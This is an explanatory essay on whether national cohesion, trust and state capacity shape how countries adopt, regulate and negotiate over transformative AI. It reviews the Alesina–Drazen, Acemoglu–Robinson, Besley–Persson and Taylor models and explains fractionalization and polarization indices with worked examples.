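# Does domestic cohesion and state capacity shape how nations handle transformative AI?

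## The question and the terms it needs

Countries differ in how united their people are and how much their governments can get done, and economists and political scientists have long argued over how much those differences matter. The question here is whether divided, distrustful or weakly governed countries handle advanced AI worse than others. If they do, division inside the United States, China or the European Union is also a problem for the rest of the world. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at over 80 percent, while Europe has concentrated on regulating the most capable models.

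*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for slower AI development while Washington could not agree on a response. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) presented the episode as a test of the federal government's "willingness and ability" to act. A government may have one without the other. It may have inspectors, money and legal powers but no majority for using them, or a majority but nobody competent to carry out its decisions.

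### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has used the term this way since 2016. It later found that most readers misunderstood the term, and suspected that loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame. Because the definition concerns effects rather than abilities, even a brilliant system would have to be deployed to meet it, and a fairly modest one could meet it if everybody used it.

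Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, as AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general and that nobody can measure performance on an endless list of tasks.

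That dispute matters less here than the gap between having a capability and using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers to show how many years may separate them. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. AI has advanced well beyond where it was when the survey was done, and question wording can shift answers by ten or fifteen years, but a 69-year gap is too large for wording to explain. If national differences in cohesion and government matter at all, they probably have much of their influence between the invention of a capability and its use.

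### Four outcomes

"Handling" a technology covers four outcomes: adopting it widely, adjusting to its social effects, controlling its risks, and making and keeping international agreements about it. A trait that helps with one can hurt another.

A united country might adopt AI faster and also race harder. The government of the United Arab Emirates, for example, sees AI as a way to industrialise, has spent huge sums on chips and talent, and appointed the world's first AI minister. A government that can commit a whole country to a technology may well spread it quickly. It may also find it easy to continue despite a warning, since nobody at home can object.

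Nagar and Eaves illustrate social adjustment with an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of Europe's population, labour became scarce, and wages rose. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there. Lords in Western Europe did not, and feudalism weakened. The power to impose a decision served the Eastern lords well and their peasants very badly, so a country's ability to act as one does not necessarily benefit everyone in it.

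A state can adopt rules to control AI's risks and still fail to enforce them well. China adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022, when American platforms had been removing deepfakes if the victim complained of a copyright violation but not if the complaint was about privacy. Nagar and Eaves add that the Chinese rules often worked poorly in practice, so the comparison is limited evidence that a more unified system controls risk better. A state that does enforce its rules may discourage firms from adopting AI. In a European Commission survey, firms listed legal barriers, such as those around liability, among their top hurdles to using it.

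International agreement is the least predictable of the four, because a leader with a united country can either sign a treaty and expect successors to keep it, or refuse to sign without losing support at home. Basu quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." A country united behind that view would be unlikely to join a pact to slow AI development.

Evidence about one outcome therefore does not carry over to the others. If high-trust countries turned out to adopt computers sooner, that would not show whether they are better at controlling a dangerous technology.

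### Cohesion and state capacity

Cohesion means low division and high trust within a country. The term is too general to measure, so researchers use narrower ones.

Fractionalization is the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Group polarization is an index that is highest when a country is split into two equal groups. *Fractionalization* (Alesina, Devleeschauwer and colleagues, 2002) uses both. If every resident belonged to a separate group, fractionalization would be at its maximum of 1, but polarization would be low because there would be no large blocs. In a country of two equal halves, fractionalization is only 0.5 and polarization is at its peak. Fractionalization is the better index if the concern is that many small groups may struggle to agree on a common school system, and polarization is better if the concern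 is that two large groups may fight over who controls the state.

Partisan polarization is the distance or hostility between supporters or politicians of rival parties. People usually mean this when they call the United States divided, but neither index takes political parties into account.

Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The World Values Survey asks respondents whether they believe this or think that they need to be very careful in dealing with people. According to Our World in Data's *Trust*, more than 60 percent give the trusting answer in Norway and Sweden, and fewer than 10 percent do in Colombia, Brazil and Peru. Trust in government is confidence in public institutions. A person who trusts strangers may still believe that government ministers are corrupt.

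State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes taxing, administering, gathering information and enforcing rules. It does not depend on whether the decisions are wise or whether anyone voted for them.

A country can be ethnically homogeneous even though its people distrust one another. Before its civil war in 1991, Somalia looked relatively homogeneous, with ethnic Somalis at about 85 percent of the population. Clan became the main line of division during and after the war, and nobody could have told from the ethnic shares alone how little Somalis trusted one another.

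Botswana is an opposite case. Alesina and colleagues give it an ethnic fractionalization of 0.41, more than twice Chile's 0.19, yet it scores 6.5 out of 10 on a corruption rating where higher means cleaner, against Chile's 5.3. Still, 0.41 is only middling by world standards. Switzerland is a stronger example. German speakers make up 65 percent of its population, French speakers 18 percent and Italian speakers 10 percent, which gives a fractionalization of about 0.53, yet few people would call the Swiss state weak.

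A country can also be politically divided without its people losing trust in one another. Britons quarrelled bitterly over leaving the European Union, yet *UK public among most trusting in world*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London, found that the share who think most people can be trusted later reached its highest level since the survey began in 1981. Any claim that divided countries do worse therefore has to be specific about the kind of division.

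### How division might matter

Suppose that countries with more division, on one of these measures, do turn out to handle technology worse. Three explanations would fit.

Division may weaken the state, which then handles technology badly. People who distrust their fellow citizens have less reason to pay taxes, since they do not expect anyone to spend the money well, and rival groups may give public jobs to their own supporters. This leaves the government too short of money and competent staff to test products, retrain workers or enforce rules when a new technology arrives.

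Division may also block decisions directly. Even when a state is capable and its agencies have excellent staff, parties or groups whose consent the law requires can withhold it. Washington in 2026 appears to fit this description better. This distinction matters in practice because hiring engineers into government would help a country whose state is weak but do little for one whose legislature is deadlocked.

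Or division may have no effect, and a third factor, such as income or colonial history, may cause both the division and the poor handling. Alesina and colleagues report that ethnic fractionalization is more common in poorer countries and in those closer to the equator. An empire that drew one border around many peoples, and built little government beyond what it needed to extract goods, would have left behind a diverse population and a weak state, with neither causing the other.

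AI can also affect how divided a country is. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterm elections. The dispute does not simply follow party lines. Basu describes a Republican president who wants nothing to slow AI development and a Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, Mike Rogers, who wants it to slow down. If AI enriches some regions and puts many people in others out of work, a researcher who measures polarization ten years later might mistake an effect of AI for a cause of the country's troubles with it.

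### Why cause is hard to establish

An omitted variable is a factor that a statistical comparison leaves out and that drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. Income is often the omitted variable. When Alesina and colleagues compared corruption ratings across 121 countries, their results depended heavily on which factors they included. In a version without income, a completely fractionalized country would score about 2.5 points worse on the ten-point scale than a perfectly homogeneous one. When they added income and the origin of each country's legal system, the difference shrank to about 1.3 points and became statistically weak. In another version, which included latitude and religion but left out world regions, more diverse countries were rated slightly less corrupt, though chance could explain the result.

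Controlling for more factors can remove part of the effect a researcher is trying to measure. If division makes countries poor, and poverty makes officials corruptible, then comparing only countries of equal income leaves out the part of division's effect on corruption that comes through poverty. Researchers therefore need a view of what causes what before they can decide whether to control for income. Alesina and colleagues concede that ethnic diversity, legal origin and the other factors overlap, which makes it very hard to tell which explanation is right.

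Reverse causation occurs when the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. For example, repressive governments can make people reluctant to reveal that they belong to an unofficial faith, so a country with a bad government may appear less religiously diverse than it is. A naive comparison would then credit diversity with producing freedom. Trust has the same problem because growth also influences trust, according to Our World in Data.

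Alesina and colleagues do not think the danger is very serious for ethnic shares over periods of 20 to 30 years, because group shares change slowly and cases like Somalia are rare. That seems reasonable, but the same reasoning does not apply to attitudes, which can change quickly. Among the oldest Britons, those born before 1945, the share who trust most people rose from 39 percent in 2018 to 56 percent in 2022. Attitudes that change that much in four years could easily be responding to events, and arguments about the United States rely most on two measures of attitudes, trust and partisan hostility.

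Identification means separating cause from correlation through a study's design. The most reliable method is random assignment, as in a drug trial, but researchers cannot randomly make some countries cohesive and others divided. Instead, they look for historical accidents that come close to random assignment. Suppose a colonial official drew a border through the middle of a single people, who have lived under two governments since. If villages on one side now have better schools, ethnic make-up cannot be the reason, and the difference between the governments becomes a much more likely one. Such accidents are rare and local, however, and what holds for villages along a border may not hold for AI laboratories in California.

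### The main positions

One camp holds that cohesion is decisive, and that a society's qualities largely determine what it gets out of a new technology. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has argued along these lines about AI. Nagar and Eaves come close to this view. They predict that AI, like the plague, will magnify existing differences between countries, but they write much more about institutions than about unity.

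Others think cohesion matters less than skills and markets. They argue that countries need engineers, competing firms, chips and electricity, and that trust can't make up for a missing internet connection when 2.2 billion people are still offline. They expect any link between cohesion and technology to fade once a comparison accounts for these factors. The finding that rich countries tend to be trusting ones is consistent with their view.

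A third opinion is that division is useful because a government finds it harder to rush into an arms race or a bad law when rivals have to agree first. *Ethnic Diversity and Economic Performance* (Alesina and La Ferrara, 2005) surveys positive effects of ethnic diversity as well as negative ones, so the opinion is not a fringe one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, appealed to a similar caution in September 2026 when he warned Congress against hurrying into rules that it did not yet understand. But private companies build AI systems, and they do not need a vote in Congress to carry on. Deadlock in Congress slows whatever requires the government's consent, including most ways of slowing the companies down.

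## Theoretical models of division, state capacity and new technology

Four theories connect division, state capacity and new technology in different ways. One, a model from economics, explains why two parties can agree that something has to be done and still do nothing for years. The theories were developed with budgets, railways, taxes and patents in mind, not AI. Theories of this kind can show that an explanation is consistent, and what else should be true if it is right. Showing that any actual country behaves that way takes evidence, which for all four is weaker than the reasoning behind them.

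### Delay

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why governments let huge budget deficits continue when everyone can see that taxes will eventually have to rise. They explain the delay as a war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

The model has two groups, each able to veto a settlement. Both want the deficit closed, but whichever gives in first will pay more than half of the new taxes. Until one does, the government covers the deficit with borrowing and inflation, which hurt both groups. Each group knows how much the delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts the other.

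Each group therefore holds out as long as the expected gain from waiting a little longer exceeds the harm from the extra inflation. The expected gain is the probability that the other group gives in during that time, multiplied by the difference between the loser's tax bill and the winner's. As time passes without a surrender, each group learns that its opponent is not among the types that delay hurts most, and eventually the group that suffers more gives in.

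The arithmetic is easier if the groups know each other's costs. Suppose delay costs each group 5 a month, and the reform imposes a burden of 100, of which the group that gives in bears 60 and the other 40, so winning is worth 20. Levin (2004), in a set of lecture notes titled *Wars of Attrition*, derives the equilibrium in which both sides fight. Each group must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting, so the monthly chance that its opponent gives in, times 20, must equal 5. Each group therefore gives in at a rate of 5/20 = 1/4 per month. The combined rate for the two groups is 1/2 per month, so the expected delay is 2 months.

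If the split is instead 80–20, winning is worth 60, each group gives in at a rate of 5/60 a month, and the expected delay rises from 2 months to 6. The chance that the dispute lasts more than half a year rises from about 5 percent to about 37 percent. The size of the reform and the cost of delay are unchanged, so the longer delay comes entirely from the less equal split. At a joint cost of 10 a month, the expected cost of the dispute is 20 in the 60–40 case and 60 in the 80–20 case, which equals the value of winning in each. With an even split, neither group would gain by holding out, so both would settle at once. If a crisis doubled each group's cost of delay to 10 a month, the expected delay in the 60–40 case would halve.

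These figures show little more than the direction of the effect. The simplified game has other equilibria, in which one side quits immediately and the other never would. Levin also points out an oddity in the equilibrium used here. If winning is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other, the player with less to gain wins two-thirds of the time. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) showed that such equilibria disappear once the payoffs from fighting vary randomly and the two sides' payoffs from quitting differ, as they surely do in politics. Alesina and Drazen avoid the problem by assuming that costs are hidden. They argue that if everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would give in at once. Their version has the same main result, that a more unequal split means a later settlement.

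They call a society cohesive if the costs are split nearly evenly and polarized if the split is very uneven. This is an unusual meaning of polarization, since two parties that loathe each other would settle immediately if the costs fell equally on their supporters, while two friendly ones could fight for months over an uneven split. The model also fixes the split in advance, so the groups cannot agree to share the burden evenly and avoid the delay. It therefore cannot explain why they fail to reach such an agreement, which is probably what one would most like to know about a polarized country.

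France in the 1920s fits the model well. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed a 20 percent across-the-board increase in income tax. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists preferred a levy on capital. For eighteen months France did nothing about its budget while inflation rose and capital left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally succeeded in 1926 with a programme much like his own from 1924. It cut taxes for the rich and raised them for people of moderate means. Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, repaired its budget quickly.

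Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, looked for the same pattern in a large sample of rich and developing countries. Governments were more likely to close large deficits or stop high inflation during a crisis, just after taking office, when one party held both the executive and the legislature, and where the executive faced fewer constraints. These findings fit the model, but some link between crises and reform would appear even if the model were wrong, because countries without a crisis have nothing to fix. The model also predicts that reform becomes more likely as time passes, but an earlier study by Hamann and Prati of inflation above 40 percent a year found that it did not. Alesina and colleagues think that countries may have learned to live with inflation, for instance by indexing payments to it, which would make holding out less painful.

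In the model, a group that would lose less from delay than from conceding never concedes. Alesina and Drazen note that France's deficits of the 1930s, which came without high inflation, remained unresolved until the Second World War. The lack of a rule on dangerous AI systems may likewise harm no voter until there is an accident, and by this logic the dispute could last until then. The model assumes, however, that both sides want the reform, which is not true of the American argument over slowing AI down.

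### Blocking

A ruler may also oppose a technology because it threatens his position. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) calls this the political replacement effect and uses it to explain why some nineteenth-century governments welcomed industrialization and others opposed it.

In their model, a ruler's income comes from taxing what citizens produce. A new technology costs nothing to adopt and raises output, and therefore his revenue. After he decides whether to adopt it, citizens learn how costly it would be to replace him, and they replace him if a new ruler would leave them better off. Refusing the technology puts him at risk because any new ruler would adopt it. He also takes a risk by adopting it, because it brings turbulence and erodes the advantages that kept him in office.

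Let g be the factor by which the technology multiplies output, and m the ruler's advantage over challengers, which is low when political competition is fierce. Let k be the number of times larger that advantage is if he keeps the old technology. He adopts the new one if

g × (½ + m) ≥ ½ + km − (g − 1),

where ½ + m and the whole right-hand side are probabilities, and so cannot go below 0 or above 1. The left side is his chance of keeping power after adopting, multiplied by the larger revenue he would then enjoy. The right side is his chance of keeping power if he blocks. The subtracted g − 1 is the gain that citizens could get by replacing him.

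Suppose that the technology raises output by 10 percent (g = 1.1) and that the ruler's advantage is twice as large under the old technology as under the new one (k = 2).

| Ruler's advantage, m | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (fierce competition) | 55% | 0.61 | 0.50 | Adopts |
| 0.35 (middling competition) | 85% | 0.94 | 1.00 | Blocks |
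| 0.50 (secure ruler) | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

With these numbers, the ruler blocks whenever m is between about 0.17 and 0.41. A ruler with fierce competitors has to deliver progress or lose office, and a fully secure one can enjoy the extra revenue without fear. A ruler in between is safe only while nothing changes. Citizens cannot buy his consent, because they could break any promise to compensate him once he had lost power. This obstacle differs from lobbying by makers of older technologies, who fear for their profits. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups that keep their political power can always use taxes to take a share of the gains.

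A foreign threat gives the ruler more reason to adopt the new technology, since a backward country is easier to invade and an invasion would also end his rule. Suppose the middling ruler in the table has an 80 percent chance of escaping invasion with the old technology and 88 percent with the new. Adopting is now worth 0.82 and blocking 0.80, so he adopts. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret Russia's turn towards industry after its defeat in the Crimean War, and Japan's under Western pressure, as responses to such threats.

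The effect of division on adoption therefore depends on how secure the ruler already is. More political competition makes a secure ruler more likely to block new technology, but makes a moderately secure ruler less likely to do so. A statistical test for a linear relationship between competition and adoption could find no effect even if the effect were strong.

The model is attractive because it is flexible, but that also makes it hard to test. Nobody has a direct measure of m for the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Robinson put the United States at the competitive end, Britain and later Germany at the secure end, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in the middle, already knowing which countries had industrialised. An absolute tsar with no parliament therefore counts as less secure than British landowners who repeatedly conceded extensions of the vote. They argue that the House of Lords and a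 strategy of gradual concessions kept the British aristocracy in control for at least a century. That may be right, but a reader could have told an equally plausible story if Britain had industrialised late.

A more basic difficulty in applying the model to AI is that it assumes the new technology is always good. A well-meaning planner would always adopt it, so every refusal is a mistake. In the model, a government that held back an AI system because it might cause a catastrophe would look the same as a tsar who kept out railways. The theory's lesson for risk control may be, at most, that rulers restrain what threatens the rulers themselves. Such rulers might restrict AI that helps their opponents organise but tolerate far more dangerous systems that help them govern.

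### Investment in the state

Both theories so far assume that a government can carry out whatever it decides. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Besley and Persson treat that ability as something earlier governments had to invest in. They divide it into fiscal capacity, such as a tax office that can find people's income, and legal capacity, such as courts and property registers that let lenders enforce contracts.

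In the model, there are two groups and two periods. The group in office in the first period decides how much to invest in the state's capacity to tax, without knowing who will govern in the second or what the country will need. If a pressing common need arises, the standard example being war, any government will spend the revenue on it. If none arises, the group in office taxes the other as heavily as the state's capacity allows and gives the money to its own supporters. The first government's decision therefore depends on whether greater capacity to tax is more likely to benefit its supporters or be used against them.

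In Besley and Persson's model, the value of an extra unit of future revenue to the governing group has two parts. The first is the chance of a common need multiplied by the value of meeting it. The second is the product of three terms: the chance that there is no common need, the extent to which governments favour their own side, and the group's chance of holding office minus its share of the taxable wealth.

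In one example, a group holds half the wealth in a country where governments give their own supporters' welfare a weight of 2 and everyone else's 0. There is a 20 percent chance of a common need worth 3. If the group has a 70 percent chance of staying in office, future revenue is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.92 to it. If its chance of staying in office is only 30 percent, the value falls to 0.28, and the group invests less in tax capacity. If the chance of a common need also drops to 5 percent, the value becomes −0.23, and the group invests nothing because the capacity would mostly benefit its opponents.

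Weakness in one kind of capacity also weakens the other. Good courts encourage lending, which raises output and gives the government more to tax, and a government that can collect more tax has a stronger reason to build courts. Instability does the most damage where the losers of a power struggle have little protection, because they have the most to lose. Besley and Persson suggest that favouritism in the model could also represent ethnic or linguistic division, which would make this the most direct theoretical link between fractionalization and a weak state. The same incentives can lead a group to build too much capacity when it expects to stay in office and use that capacity against others.

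Their example of the effect of stability is England after 1688. The Whigs dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, while taxes rose from 16 to 20 percent of national income. Between 1803 and 1812, during the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could raise 36 percent.

Besley and Persson also compared countries by the share of years each had spent in external wars between 1816, or independence if later, and 1975. Countries that had spent a larger share of those years at war had more private credit relative to national income and relied more on income taxes. A history of parliamentary democracy was also correlated with several of the same measures of capacity. Besley and Persson rightly do not claim that these correlations show causation. Some of them weaken when countries are compared only within the same region, which suggests that much of the pattern reflects differences between regions such as Western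 Europe and Africa. The data also omit states that lost wars badly enough to disappear, and states that could already raise money may have been more ready to fight.

The theory's most useful point for AI is that state capacity takes time to build. A government facing a sudden technological danger has to work with the agencies its predecessors chose to build, and national unity cannot quickly produce experienced inspectors. But the theory concerns courts and tax offices, and a state that is excellent at collecting income tax may have nobody who can test an advanced AI system.

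### Threat against division

Foreign danger, discussed above as a reason to permit new technology and to build a state, is also part of political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity." In *The Politics of Innovation*, Taylor (2016) argues that how innovative a country is ultimately depends on the balance between its domestic rivalries and the foreign threats it faces, rather than on its domestic institutions and policies.

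According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Taylor's university, progress in science and technology creates winners and losers, and the losers use politics to resist it. If nothing outweighs their resistance, innovation stagnates. A foreign threat can outweigh it, because innovation lets a country build its own weapons or earn the foreign currency it needs for essential imports. Governments under threat therefore override the losers and pay for research, education and contacts with foreign experts.

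In a set of slides, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor measures innovation by patents per head, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. He then scores each country's threat balance from 1 (domestic tensions dominate) to 5 (external threats dominate). Signs of a high score include few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, a long recent history of external conflict, and no recent civil war.

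He ranks military disputes from 1975 to 1995 by seriousness, from no action through threats, displays of force and the use of force to war, and reports that higher levels of threat went with higher innovation rates. The correlations are modest. His chart's scale ends at 0.35, and even a correlation that high would account for only about 12 percent of the variation between countries. He also compares innovation with democracy and market freedom over the same years and concludes that good domestic institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. As counterexamples he cites twenty strong and durable democracies that are not top innovators, including Botswana, India, Norway and Australia. These cases show that democracy alone is not enough, but few people claim that it is, and institutions could still help without guaranteeing success.

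A review of the book, also headed *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), finds the argument very persuasive but treats the case studies as plausibility probes, or first checks on whether a theory deserves a full test. The measures are more doubtful. Strikes and inequality may be low *because* a country has prospered through innovation, which would be reverse causation. Food imports depend on climate and farmland as much as on insecurity. Combining threat and tension in one score hides the effect of each, since a country with plenty of both can get the same score as a country with neither. A large military budget could also lead a country into both more disputes and more research.

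Even if every correlation held up, patents would still measure only invention, not how widely inventions were used or whether governments kept them safe. A laboratory that skipped safety tests would, if anything, file its patents sooner. Taylor's theory offers a reasonable explanation of why rivalry with China might advance American AI despite bitter domestic politics, but it gives no reason to think that the rivalry would make that AI safer.

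### Where the theories conflict

The models differ most on the effects of concentrated power. In war-of-attrition models, a dominant party settles the dispute quickly, at the losers' expense. In Besley and Persson's model, however, political systems that protect the losers generally build stronger states, so concentrating power may speed up a decision now but weaken the agencies that have to carry out later ones. Foreign threats also have conflicting effects. They give rival groups a common reason to invest in the state, but they make it riskier to go slowly with a dangerous technology.

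The table extends the four theories beyond their original scope. It does so most for international agreements, because none of the theories models how domestic constraints affect bargaining with other countries.

| Theory | Adopting widely | Adjusting to social effects | Controlling risks | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and Drazen: delay | Slower where adoption needs a law with unequal costs | Late, with the weaker group paying most | Late, unless a crisis comes or one side dominates | Slower where one group at home bears most of the cost |
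| Acemoglu and Robinson: blocking | Least likely at middling competition; likelier under foreign threat | Rulers who fear the public may hold back education | Rulers restrain what threatens their own power | Less attractive if restraint invites attack |
| Besley and Persson: investment | Helped by courts and credit, which division weakens | Weaker where groups expect to lose power or share few interests | Weaker for the same reason; past wars may have built capacity | Easier to carry out with a capable state; no prediction about willingness |
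| Taylor: threat against division | Faster invention under threat; adoption not measured | Governments under threat override the losers | No prediction; threat rewards speed | Less attractive while the threat lasts |
| **Conflict** | **Rivalry at home slows technology for Taylor, but fierce competition speeds it for Acemoglu and Robinson** | **Dominance by one group ends delay, but weak protection for the losers undermines the state** | **Foreign threat builds capacity, but also makes caution costlier** | **Foreign threat strengthens the state that would carry out a pact, but weakens the wish to sign one** |

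## How fractionalization, trust and state capacity are measured

No country's statistics include the quantities in these models, such as a ruler's advantage over his challengers or the share of a tax bill that each group expects to bear. To test the theories, researchers therefore measure division and state capacity with substitutes: the sizes of ethnic groups, survey answers, tax receipts and expert opinions. A country can look united on one of these and badly divided on another, so some of the disagreement over whether cohesion matters is about which substitute to use.

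### Fractionalization

The fractionalization index is one minus the sum of the squared group shares:

F = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i. Squaring that share gives the chance that two randomly chosen residents both belong to group i. The sum of the squares is the chance that they belong to the same group, and F is the chance that they belong to different groups. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. *Measuring the Ethno-Linguistic Fractionalization (ELF) Index at the Micro-Level* (Bormann, 2026) describes F as one of the most widely used measures in the social sciences, common in work on civil war, growth and party systems.

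Much of that popularity goes back to 1997, when economists William Easterly and Ross Levine linked ethnic diversity to Africa's slow growth. They took their group shares from the *Atlas Narodov Mira*, which Soviet ethnographers published in 1964. The atlas sorts people mainly by language. Fearon (2003) points out in *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World* that the ethnographers treated all Spanish speakers in Latin America as one group, which made the region look more uniform than it is.

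Alesina and colleagues published a dataset in 2003 that measures ethnic, linguistic and religious fractionalization separately. It covers about 650 ethnic groups in 190 countries. Among countries with more than a million people, the ethnic scores run from 0.002 in South Korea to 0.93 in Uganda. The ethnic shares came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for 124 countries, and from the CIA, reference books on minorities and a few national censuses for the rest. When sources gave clearly different scores, they used the source that covered the largest share of the population. If several covered all of it, they used the one that listed the most groups.

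Bolivia shows what the separation achieves. Its ethnic shares in the dataset are 30.38 percent Aymara, 30.38 percent Quechua, 25.32 percent mestizo (of mixed descent), 10.13 percent white and 3.80 percent other. So

F = 1 − (0.3038² + 0.3038² + 0.2532² + 0.1013² + 0.0380²) = 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

Spanish is the mother tongue of 87.65 percent of Bolivians, Quechua of 8.15 percent, Aymara of 3.24 percent, Guarani of 0.12 percent and other languages of 0.84 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 0.776, almost all of it from Spanish, so F is only 0.22. Bolivia is therefore as diverse as Tanzania by ethnicity and slightly less diverse than the United States by language.

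Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the theory of how division does harm. Bolivia has little division of the kind that keeps people from understanding one another, but if the harm comes from one group shutting the others out of power, the ethnic figure is a much better guide. Until a revolt in 1952, whites, about a tenth of the population, dominated Bolivia's governments, and a literacy requirement kept most people from voting.

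### Group polarization

Fractionalization rises with the number of groups, but many theories of conflict concern a large minority facing a majority. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, therefore use a different formula:

P = 4 Σ sᵢ²(1 − sᵢ)

F can also be written as Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). P differs only in multiplying each term by another sᵢ, which gives large groups more weight, and multiplying the sum by 4, which sets the maximum at 1. For two equal groups, P = 4 × 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 1. For ten equal groups, P = 4 × 10 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.36.

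| Population | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One group of two-thirds, two of one-sixth | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Guatemala: 55% Ladino (mestizo), 42% Maya, 3% other | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The second row comes from *Measuring Ethnic Fractionalization in Africa* (Posner 2004), which uses it to show that F can be 0.50 in two countries where political competition differs. When two groups are equal in size, each can hope to win control of the state, so a small gain in turnout matters a great deal to both. A group with two-thirds of the population doesn't need to worry about small changes in turnout.

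With exactly two groups, P is twice F, so both indices rank countries in the same order. In very diverse countries, the two indices move in opposite directions.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that polarization was linked to civil war but fractionalization was not. Alesina and colleagues, who used a related polarization index, found that fractionalization was somewhat better at predicting growth and the quality of government. They suggest that both results could be right, because two big blocs are more likely to fight a war while many small groups are more likely to squabble over public money. This explanation is sensible, but it came after the results, and a researcher with two indices to choose from has two chances of finding a link. In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) found that both indices, and a third that includes the distance between groups, were correlated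 with conflict.

### Which groups count

Both formulas need a list of groups, and most of the disputes are about the list. Fearon compiled one with 820 groups in 160 countries, leaving out any group below 1 percent of the population. He writes that researchers would ideally ask a random sample of residents to name their country's main groups. Nobody had run such a survey worldwide, so he relied on reference works and studies of single countries.

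Fearon's list for the United States is white, black, Hispanic and Asian. The Soviet atlas lists "Americans", a group that includes black Americans, followed by Jews, Germans, Italians, Mexicans and several others, down to Swedes and Anglo-Canadians. An index that puts black and white Americans in one group leaves out what most Americans would probably call their country's main ethnic division. Across all countries, though, Fearon's scores and the Soviet ones correlate at 0.75. He finds this fairly reassuring, but notes that they share only a little more than half of their variation.

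Posner objects that most lists of ethnic groups include groups that play no separate part in politics. Easterly and Levine attributed Kenya's poor economic policies to rivalry among three ethnic coalitions, the Kikuyu, the Luo and the Kalenjin. But the fractionalization score they used for Kenya, 0.83, was calculated from the 21 groups in the atlas. Using only the three coalitions gives 0.57. Posner argues that an index used to test a theory about competition over policy should be based on the groups that compete.

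Posner recalculated fractionalization for 42 African countries, counting only the groups that competed over economic policy, which he identified from histories, academic articles and news reports. The average score fell from 0.65 to 0.38. Botswana, which has 0.41 in the dataset of Alesina and colleagues, fell to zero, so it is no longer a good example of a diverse country with a clean government. A few scores rose. Burundi's went from 0.04 to 0.26 because the atlas used for the original scores had merged Hutus and Tutsis, the two sides in decades of killing, into one group there and in Rwanda.

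Posner's method may be circular, because he looks at a country's politics to decide which groups count and then uses the result to explain its politics. He replies that he records who takes part in the competition over policy and ignores how the policy turned out. This answers most of the objection, but a failing economy could still bring a dormant group into politics and so onto his list. Posner accepts that lists go out of date. The Kalenjin, for example, became a major force in Kenya only after Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded to the presidency in 1978.

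He also says that his index is suitable only for studying economic policy, and that a study of secession, for example, would need a different list of groups. By the same reasoning, a study of how countries regulate AI would need its own list, and in many countries the main groups on it might not be ethnic.

### Identity, income and time

Somalia's fractionalization score is 0.08 in the Soviet atlas, which classes nearly everyone as Somali, and 0.81 in the dataset of Alesina and colleagues, who counted clans. Posner scores it at zero. Fearon thinks either way of counting Somalis is plausible, but warns that a researcher who knows about the civil war will be inclined to count clans, which then makes Somalia evidence that diversity leads to conflict.

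Botswana's Tswana majority consists of eight subtribes that matter socially and politically. Fearon argues that if Botswana had collapsed, people would have cited those subtribes as the reason. The country's success may even be why the Tswana now look like one group, in which case prosperity produced the homogeneity rather than resulting from it.

The standard formulas also leave out how different the groups are. Belarus and Cyprus have almost the same fractionalization in Fearon's data, 0.37 and 0.36, but Belarusians and Russians speak closely related languages, while Greek and Turkish come from separate language families. Fearon built a second index that counts two groups as partly alike if their languages are related. On this index, Belarus falls to 0.22 and Cyprus stays at 0.36. Language is still a rough guide to how different groups are, since Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims spoke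 much the same language when they fought a war in the 1990s.

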